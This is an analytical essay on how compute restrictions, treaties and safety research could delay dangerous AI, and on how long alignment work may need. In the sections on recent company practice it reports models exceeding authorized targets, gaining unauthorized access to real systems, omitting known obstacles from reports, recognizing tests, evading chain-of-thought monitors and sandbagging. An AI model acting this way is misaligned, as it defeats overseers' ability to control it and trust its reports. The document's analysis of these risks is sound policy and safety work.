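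Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and calculate how fast the requirement fell. But many companies keep their training compute secret, so the result can depend on a handful of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho makes a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says his guess could easily change.

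The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability, and finds that this amount halves about every two months. That is the relevant rate for a follower, but it may partly reflect distillation. A distilled model seems to need very little compute if nobody counts what went into training the model it learned from.

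| Compute growth per year (h) | Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Delay from halving compute | Delay from a twelvefold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 months | 17 months |
| 2.5 | 2 | 5 months | 19 months |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 3 | 3 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 10 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 50 | 6 weeks | 5 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which used perhaps a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, offers a rough check on these figures. It came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower on Epoch's index. The best score on that index has been rising by 14 points a year, so five points add about four months, for a total lag of around seven. For a sixteenfold shortage, the formula gives eight or nine months if h is 5 and a is 10, but almost nineteen at the illustrative rates. This is only one case, but the faster rates seem closer to one Chinese developer's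 experience so far, perhaps because it could learn from American models.

### Experiments need compute too

In the formula, algorithmic progress does not depend on how many chips a developer has. But researchers test new methods by training models with them, and a method that works on a small model often fails on a large one. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer of these tests.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the limiting case, in which algorithmic progress depends only on the compute spent on experiments. Under this assumption, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute starts to double every two years instead of every year, AI capabilities advance at half their former speed.

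Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will succeed at half of month-long software tasks in 2033, whereas the past trend suggests 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years, because more of the progress it requires falls in the slow years. As a partial test, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods for every size. Time horizon rose with training compute much as the model predicts, though they do not consider two families decisive.

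Under their assumption, a one-time cut also causes a longer delay. If a country's compute doubles every year and it loses half, it is a year behind in chips. If everything else depends on chips, it eventually falls a year behind in algorithms too, and the formula for the delay becomes ln k / ln h. With h = 2, halving compute causes a delay of twelve months instead of five, and a twelvefold shortage causes a delay of about three and a half years instead of seventeen months. The extra delay builds up gradually because a developer that loses chips keeps the methods it already has.

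*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that help large models far more than small ones, so a developer without enough chips to train large models would get less out of the same ideas. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. At one small scale in the study's experiments, it was 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and with thirty times the compute it was 26 times as efficient. The study attributes 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help large models more. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate to models about 100,000 times larger.

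Other evidence suggests that good ideas take little compute to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Researchers with only eight H100 chips could have developed half of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. However, counting innovations gives a small one the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress.

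### Leaks and AI researchers

A shortage of experiments matters less to a developer that can learn from experiments run elsewhere. A Chinese company that learns from American work keeps improving its algorithms even if it runs few experiments of its own, so the shorter delays from the original formula fit it better. The longer delays apply to a country that has to discover everything for itself, and to a worldwide cap that leaves nobody to copy from.

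AI systems have also begun to do part of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

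If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that a year brought a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, halving a developer's compute would delay it by three months instead of five. But each month would bring more progress, so a three-month delay could leave as large a gap in capability as a five-month delay did before. A restricted developer could also run fewer AI researchers, since they need the same scarce chips.

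The formula no longer holds if advances in AI speed up AI research itself, so that progress accelerates from month to month. The leader could then turn a gap of a few months into an enormous advantage. Ho doubts this will happen because he expects compute to remain a bottleneck, but he doesn't rule it out. In another Epoch report, Phil Trammell points out that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which could slow them down.

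### When more actors can afford a capability

The discussion so far has assumed that the restricted developer is a single country trying to keep up with the frontier. Governments may also want to keep a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, away from everyone they distrust. For that purpose, the falling cost of developing the capability matters more than how far any developer lags behind the frontier.

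Sytsma (2026) models this problem in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organization RAND. In the model, each actor acquires a capability if its value to them exceeds its cost. After someone demonstrates the capability at the frontier, the cost of copying it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, including many that governments would rather exclude. Enforcement becomes more expensive as their number grows and may eventually cost more than governments can sustain, even if policy doesn't change.

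Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 50% a year, the cost falls to about $50 million in two years and $2.5 million in four. Perhaps five untrustworthy actors would spend $1 billion on it, fifty would spend $50 million, and several thousand would spend $2.5 million. An intelligence agency might be able to watch fifty actors, but not thousands.

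Export controls and rules on renting chips raise the cost for these actors. In the example, a control that doubles the cost postpones each stage by just under six months. Sytsma concludes that such tools buy limited time but can't contain a capability permanently. Governments can extend that time by choosing enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. Tracking chips as they leave the factory might be one such method, because there are few factories however many buyers there are.

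In the long run, Sytsma would shift attention from the models to whatever else an actor needs to do harm. A terrorist with excellent AI advice on biology still needs a laboratory and materials, which may stay scarce even after the model is cheap. The framework suits terrorists and small states better than it suits China, which can already afford almost any AI capability and has more trouble obtaining chips than paying for them.

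An actor that copies a capability also has to pay to run the model, but that is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

### Compute overhang

A restriction may also lose some of its delay when it ends. The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives the example of a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can train with far more compute than before. Capabilities then grow very fast, or jump, until they return to their old trend. At the current rate of improvement estimated by Epoch, a dollar would buy about seven times as much chip performance after five years. A jump could be more dangerous than steady growth because safety researchers would have had no chance to study the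 models in between.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. After a restriction, developers might resume their old rate of growth or catch up completely with where they would have been without it. The post predicts something in between.

The length of the delay depends heavily on whether chip production and algorithmic research continue during the restriction. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years. At the illustrative rates, effective compute would otherwise have grown 36-fold in that time. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, developers can make the whole 36-fold jump when the freeze ends, and the two-year delay largely disappears. If chip production continues but algorithmic research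 stops, they can jump only fourfold, which recovers about nine months and leaves a delay of about fifteen. If both stop, the full two-year delay remains.

One reply to the overhang objection is that overhangs are rare in other technologies. The LessWrong post found no clear example, although land speed records and the American navy between the world wars came close in some respects. This history may not be a good guide to AI. AI Impacts notes that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper.

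Gloor (2023) offers a different reply in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. He divides AI development into a period in which companies rapidly increase their spending on training and a later one in which they already spend as much as they are willing to, so compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. Racing through the first period uses up the room for a sudden jump, which makes later progress smoother. But this helps only if dangerous AI arrives in the second period, because racing just brings it sooner if it arrives in the first.

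Spending on AI has risen a great deal since Gloor wrote, and Epoch now estimates capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. Less of the first period is therefore left, which slightly strengthens the overhang objection unless dangerous AI is also close.

Governments can also limit the jump. Gloor suggests that a commission of experts could approve larger training runs one at a time, so that a restriction could end gradually. Construction also takes time, and Epoch AI estimates about two years for the largest data centers. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major upgrade to a chip factory. When export controls end, a country that couldn't buy chips has no idle stock and has to order and install them first. The objection is much stronger against a cap on training that leaves the chips in place, because companies could use them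 to serve customers during the cap and switch them to training the day it ended.

### A worldwide cap

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would restrict AI training, chips and research together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until developers can continue safely, which might take decades. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform.

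| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in monitored data centers |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and even at full speed they would need two years to perform that many operations. Breaking the limit in secret would therefore require a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide. People could keep using existing AI models.

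A limit on training sets h to 1, because nobody's largest training run can grow. Only algorithmic progress can then bring a dangerous capability closer. Suppose developers now train with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ with today's methods. That is a thousand times the limit of 10²⁴, so someone can reach it legally once algorithms are a thousand times as efficient. The table compares this with a world without the limit, where training compute grows fivefold a year.

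| Algorithmic progress per year | Arrival without a cap | Arrival with a fixed cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 6.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 times | 7 months | 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

These delays are far longer than those from halving one country's compute, but they depend on how low governments set the limit. If they set it only ten times below the dangerous level, the delay would be about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest.

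The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold progress a year, so the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink by two-thirds every year, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the draft's commentary describes as doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

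For this reason the draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis stays legal. The concern includes sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. The transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery could undermine the limits with little warning. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to the frontier.

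In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research. That is right if algorithms improve sixtyfold a year or if governments set the cap close to the dangerous level. If progress is slower and the cap is low, a limit on training alone could last for years. A low cap would also slow algorithmic progress somewhat by ruling out large experiments, though the draft would leave small ones unmonitored.

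The draft agreement leaves the overhang in place. Factories could keep making AI chips, and a country that left the agreement could quickly turn its data centers back to training. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think monitoring can make the chips safe enough.

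AI that can do research is a greater threat to the plan. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If such a model can improve algorithms by itself, limits on human researchers become much less effective, and small hidden clusters become dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. OpenAI's researchers now rely on coding agents far more than they did then, so the same agreement would probably gain less time today unless it also restricted what existing models may work on.

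## What safety research could do with the extra time

A few extra months would let AI companies fix faults they already know about and study their newest models before they build the next ones. One to three years might be enough to develop reliable tests of whether a model is safe, which nobody has now. Ten years would also allow time for the theoretical work that some researchers think alignment requires. These are guesses, and only the first has much evidence behind it.

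In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sorted strategies by how much lead time each would have and estimated the risk under each. Under Plan C, a responsible leading company can slow down for several months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes detailed advice for a company in that position, which its writers call "a very rough draft". No AI has ever taken control from people, so estimates like Greenblatt's cannot be calculated from past cases. They rest on judgments about how hard alignment is, how much research the time would allow and how well people would use it. They are more useful for comparing plans than for predicting what will happen.

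### How long researchers think they need

Forecasts of how long alignment will take range from a few years to several decades. In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to align a superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured. The post *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the commitment but expressed doubt that the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. The four-year forecast was never fairly tested, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left.

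Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, expect a much longer wait. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they think that learning enough to resume AI development safely after a worldwide halt could take "decades of dedicated research".

Anthropic's alignment researchers have proposed a method that might take only months. They think existing techniques could align the first AI systems that match people at most tasks. Developers would audit a model in many ways while training it. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would make a quick guess at the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. If each attempt took six weeks and the fourth one worked, the whole process would take about half a year. But repeated attempts select for models that pass the audits, and a model can pass by hiding its faults,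 so the method's reliability depends on the quality of the audits.

Much of this disagreement is about which problem researchers have to solve. Anthropic's proposal covers early systems whose mistakes people could still catch and undo. Barnett and Scher are thinking of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, where one mistake could be permanent. Someone could consistently believe that aligning the early systems will take a year and that aligning superintelligence will take thirty years.

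To see how such wide uncertainty affects the value of extra time, suppose the work needs between three months and thirty years, with each doubling in that range equally likely.

| Extra time | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% |
| 2 years | 43% |
| 10 years | 77% |

Extending the delay from six months to two years adds 29 percentage points, and the next eight years add only 34. The percentages come entirely from the assumption, but anyone this uncertain should value the early months of a delay far more than the same number of later months. Someone who is sure the problem needs twenty years should see almost no value in a six-month delay, unless it makes a longer one possible.

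### What companies have done in weeks and months

OpenAI recently made its agents much better at staying within their limits, as measured by a test it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The test examines what a model does when its task is very difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

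That is fast progress on a specific fault, but a model with zero failures on one test could still fail in many other situations. Even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, and companies run agents on millions of tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions OpenAI's results partly on these grounds. In some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always wrote about being tested or about how its answer would be scored, and the post criticizes OpenAI for publishing a comparison with Astra on this point for only three tests.

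The new model is also harder to monitor. Developers do this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra did better on alignment tests while its chain of thought became less useful for monitoring. Researchers who study only the test scores would see an improvement, even though they are now less able to check whether it is real.

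OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer giving up time for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company made the decision in late September. It had planned to release the model in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than eight weeks after confirming the decision.

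In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the safety results OpenAI published with the new model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, they become harder to control and the tests become more misleading.

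OpenAI was willing to give up a release, and within weeks it had a replacement that it considered fit for the public. Its models were not clearly better aligned after those weeks than they had been before GPT-6.1. The frontier was also delayed only slightly, since the replacement was OpenAI's most capable released model for cybersecurity and came out at most about seven weeks after the earliest date planned for GPT-6.1.

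In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes Anthropic spent August making in response. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents about earlier models.

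Anthropic knew about the faults and kept releasing models that had them, presumably because other work seemed more urgent. This makes a delay of a few months look more valuable, because a company with a list of known faults can use even six weeks well. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies also slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety after this summer's incidents.

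### What changed in a year

Over a full year the record is worse. In summer 2025 Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog about computer security. Safety researchers worked on the problem throughout, but the models became more capable and started to cause real incidents.

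In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training mattered less to their judgment, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so closer access might have changed their conclusion in either direction.

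If METR is right, people are fairly safe from these models because the models' capabilities are weak, and that protection will disappear as the models improve. A delay at the frontier would preserve it for as long as the delay lasted, even if nobody did any safety research. To keep people safe afterwards, developers would need strong evidence that their models are aligned.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests where researchers could look for that evidence. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of the results. Two of these arguments support only "somewhat unlikely" when taken separately. Combining the arguments into a stronger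 conclusion is reasonable if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But models that recognize tests could distort both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models that Anthropic uses for comparison. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Extra time would be especially useful for finding evidence that does not depend on a model's behavior in tests. One possible source is interpretability research, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal calculations. Anthropic's proposed audits already include such research.

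Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the field lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She would therefore put off most talk of auditing and verification until companies and outside investigators have published far more evidence. With that evidence, competitors could copy what works, and scientists without a financial interest in moving quickly could check the conclusions.

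A company could publish much of its existing safety work within months. Agreeing on shared standards would take longer, perhaps one to three years, because researchers would have to test each method on several companies' models and check whether it predicted how those models behaved in use. Even then, they would not know whether the same methods apply to much stronger models.

Some of the past year's failures came from oversights rather than difficult science. According to the security blog, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous help with chemistry and biology. A slower release schedule would give staff more chance to catch such mistakes, though someone would still have to look for them.

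The same researchers could probably do more during a slowdown than the year's record suggests, because the models they were trying to assess kept changing. By the time a team has found out why one model deceives its users, the company may have replaced it with one trained differently. If frontier models had stayed the same from summer 2025, the year's work would have gone into models whose faults researchers already partly understood. Nobody can say how much better the result would have been, but a higher risk rating in 2026 is weak evidence that another year would be useless.

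### Whether safety research needs newer models

A pause that stops new models could also stop some safety research. Amodei has argued that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By the same reasoning, today's models may be too weak to teach them about those of 2028. Anthropic's risk report raises the concern that models' abilities and tendencies might both change suddenly with scale. If they do, a safety method that works on every existing model could fail on the next.

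Recent experience partly supports this. Researchers could not have studied how GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors by experimenting only on models that rarely manage it. They can train a weaker model to imitate the behavior, but the imitation may lack whatever makes Astra's evasion hard to catch.

Researchers who work on theory need new models much less, so a pause would not interrupt their work. *The Plan*, an older post by one of them, said that people were fundamentally confused about what goals and agency are, and that nearly all the gains would come from reducing that confusion. The researcher did not expect to solve the whole problem within two years, but he thought partial progress on theory was worth more than anything else he could do with the time. He would have considered changing strategy only if dangerous AI were about 18 to 24 months away. However, theoretical work has so far produced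 little that developers can use, and Anthropic's alignment researchers don't consider it tractable in the short term.

The practical disagreement is about how long researchers could keep learning from existing models. METR's review suggests they would not run out of questions quickly. If Anthropic can't confidently rule out misalignment in the models it had in July 2026, researchers could spend months or more on those models alone. The case for newer models becomes stronger in the second or third year of a pause, when researchers have probably found the easier faults and could use newer models to learn which of their methods still work.

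A staged slowdown might teach researchers more than a complete stop of the same length. Suppose a government can delay the frontier by twelve months, and researchers learn most of what they will learn from a new model in the first three months. If developers stop for a year, researchers have one model to study and learn less from it in the last nine months. If developers instead wait an extra three months after each of four successive models, researchers get four productive study periods and can check whether what they learned from one model holds for the next. Amodei's proposed waiting period works this way.

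A serious drawback of staging is that each new model adds risk and brings developers closer to capabilities that nobody can control. Anyone who thinks the next model might be the dangerous one should prefer to stop now. With ten years, governments could combine the two policies by stopping first and then allowing slightly stronger models one at a time, but only while researchers could show that their methods still worked.

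### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a month near the frontier is more valuable now than it was in 2023. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement. In an exchange covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin noted that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

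The benefit depends mostly on how much of the work AI cannot do. Suppose AI does half of a safety project ten times as fast as people, and people do the other half at their usual speed. A project that used to take ten months then takes five and a half. If AI can do 80% of the work, the project takes 2.8 months. In these cases, a month of research near the frontier would be worth about two to three and a half months of earlier research. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed of a project if people still had to do half the work.

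People will probably keep the job of checking results longest, since they have the least reason to trust an AI system with it. Anthropic's risk report discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A misaligned model helping with alignment research could do this by designing experiments that look sensible but miss its own faults. Anthropic judges that it could probably prevent a catastrophe from such behavior in its current models, but stronger models would be harder to check.

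AI may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR had tested before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. That weakness does more harm in alignment research, where deciding what to measure is much of the problem, than in work to make training cheaper, where cost is easy to measure.

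A company six months ahead can slow down for about six months in total before a rival catches up. If AI will make safety researchers three times as productive next year, the company should save most of its lead until then and use only enough of it now to fix known faults. It should also prepare by listing experiments for the AI systems to run and working out how people will check them.

Saving the lead is risky because nobody may notice when the right moment to use it arrives. METR judged Mythos 5 likely unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it did not have enough hard tasks to find the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic's best tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, because the models solve nearly all of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that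 catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer waits for an unmistakable signal, its AI systems may already be speeding up capabilities research by then, which would make each week of delay harder to get.

A limit on total compute also reduces the amount of automated safety research. A rule that limits training but lets chips run existing models would avoid much of this loss, provided that somebody made sure the models were used for safety research.

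### How much of a lead goes to safety

By Scott Alexander's estimate on Astral Codex Ten, current safety rules would use little time, although opponents often argue that they would let China catch up with the United States. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He thought training GPT-6 would likely cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

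Alexander equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years. His figures imply the following losses of time on the logarithmic scale used earlier to turn shortages into delays.

| Policy | American compute lead | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 times | None |
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules that add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
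| Selling advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses projections from the Institute for Progress that Alexander cites. They depend on which chips the US lets China buy and how many it buys, but no plausible correction would make the effect of safety rules comparable. If the lead is only as long as China's measured lag of four to eight months, rules that add 2% would use up a day or two of it.

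Companies could follow all the rules in Alexander's estimate and still use nearly all of their lead to build stronger models. Spending three months on safety would use fifteen to thirty times as much of their time as his 2% rules do.

Companies have made larger promises, with mixed results. OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to superintelligence alignment, which would have been a serious commitment, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Calvin points out that the policy's third version dropped this commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

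Amodei also lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but he thinks that in several cases the company had to make them for other reasons. Amodei argues that a responsible company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but it gives the company a reason to avoid any slowdown long enough to make it fall behind.

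A lead over China does not remove this pressure, because American companies also compete with one another. If Anthropic waited three months to study a model, OpenAI could overtake it long before any Chinese company did. A company can delay without being overtaken only for as long as its lead over its nearest competitor, which may be a few weeks even when the country is many months ahead. Cotra thinks companies could slow down more on their own, but that lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards. The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies acting alone will give up a release or spend several weeks on repairs after something has gone wrong, but none has yet stopped building stronger models for a year to find out whether its existing ones are safe.

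## How long rules and treaties take, and whether restrictions help

A long slowdown probably needs rules that bind every leading developer, and governments make such rules slowly. Four earlier international regimes took eleven to eighteen years to go from a first warning to working rules. American state laws on AI have taken about three to four years, but they mostly require companies to disclose information. Chip restrictions are likely to delay dangerous AI by months or a few years, much less time than treaties have usually needed. That delay might still give governments time to finish a treaty if they start preparing early.

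### From first warning to working rules

| Rules | First warning | Adopted | Working | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | American plan for international control, June 1946 | 1957 | First inspections, 1962 | 16 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test, May 1974 | February 1978 | April 1992 | 18 years |
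| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Study of the damage from CFCs, June 1974 | September 1987 | First limits, July 1989 | 15 years |
| EU AI Act | European Commission white paper, February 2020 | June 2024 | General-purpose models, August 2025; high-risk uses, December 2027 | 5.5 to 8 years |
| California's frontier AI law | Open letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 years |
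| New York's frontier AI law | The same letter | December 2025 | January 2027 | 4 years |

The four international regimes took about fifteen years on average to start working. An AI treaty that took as long, counting from the March 2023 letter, would start working in 2038. The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, though. For example, counting from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953 cuts the IAEA's time from sixteen years to about eight.

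The state laws were quicker partly because they require less. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the laws don't limit how capable a model may be. Each law also needed approval from only one legislature and one governor.

The EU AI Act shows that a law can exist for years before it has much effect. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them by sixteen months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

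An executive order is faster than any of these, but a new president can cancel it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above a certain size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why the Nuclear Suppliers Group took eighteen years

*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government archives to explain why the Nuclear Suppliers Group left its work unfinished for most of two decades. The members quickly agreed on a list of nuclear goods and published guidelines for selling them, but they could not agree on whether a buyer should have to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors or only those that used imported goods.

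France refused the stricter rule. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and thought tying exports to the treaty was discriminatory. The Carter administration, which cared most about stopping the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, moved that question to a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible, told Stewart that this had kicked the dispute over inspections "into the long grass". The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

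Pakistan benefited from the gap. By 1976 Britain suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that can drive either an elevator or a centrifuge. The group had no rules for goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and it soon stopped meeting. British officials decided to control their own exports only in October 1978, the same year Pakistan had working centrifuges, and they then had to approach other countries one at a time.

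The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then agreed on rules for dual-use goods within thirteen months. A working group wrote the rules in four meetings. France had decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the members could also agree to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear plants.

In the nuclear case, one unwilling supplier was enough to delay a central rule for more than fifteen years. Restricting chipmaking machines was easier because few countries make them. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls within about a year of the American rules of October 2022. A worldwide limit on AI would be more like the nuclear case, since any country with enough chips could delay it.

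### What a crisis can speed up

Work toward the Montreal Protocol also moved slowly until May 1985, when British scientists reported a frightening discovery, a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol 28 months later, after only nine months of formal negotiation. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and ten to sign a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

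Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that extreme threats can lead countries, even rivals, to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. They suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a clear experimental result could have the same effect.

In the fastest cases, however, governments had done much of the work before the crisis. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and governments had signed a general convention on ozone two months before news of the ozone hole. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the suppliers' working group in 1991, said the problem of dual-use goods was well known before the Gulf War. He credited the war with winning the support needed for an early agreement.

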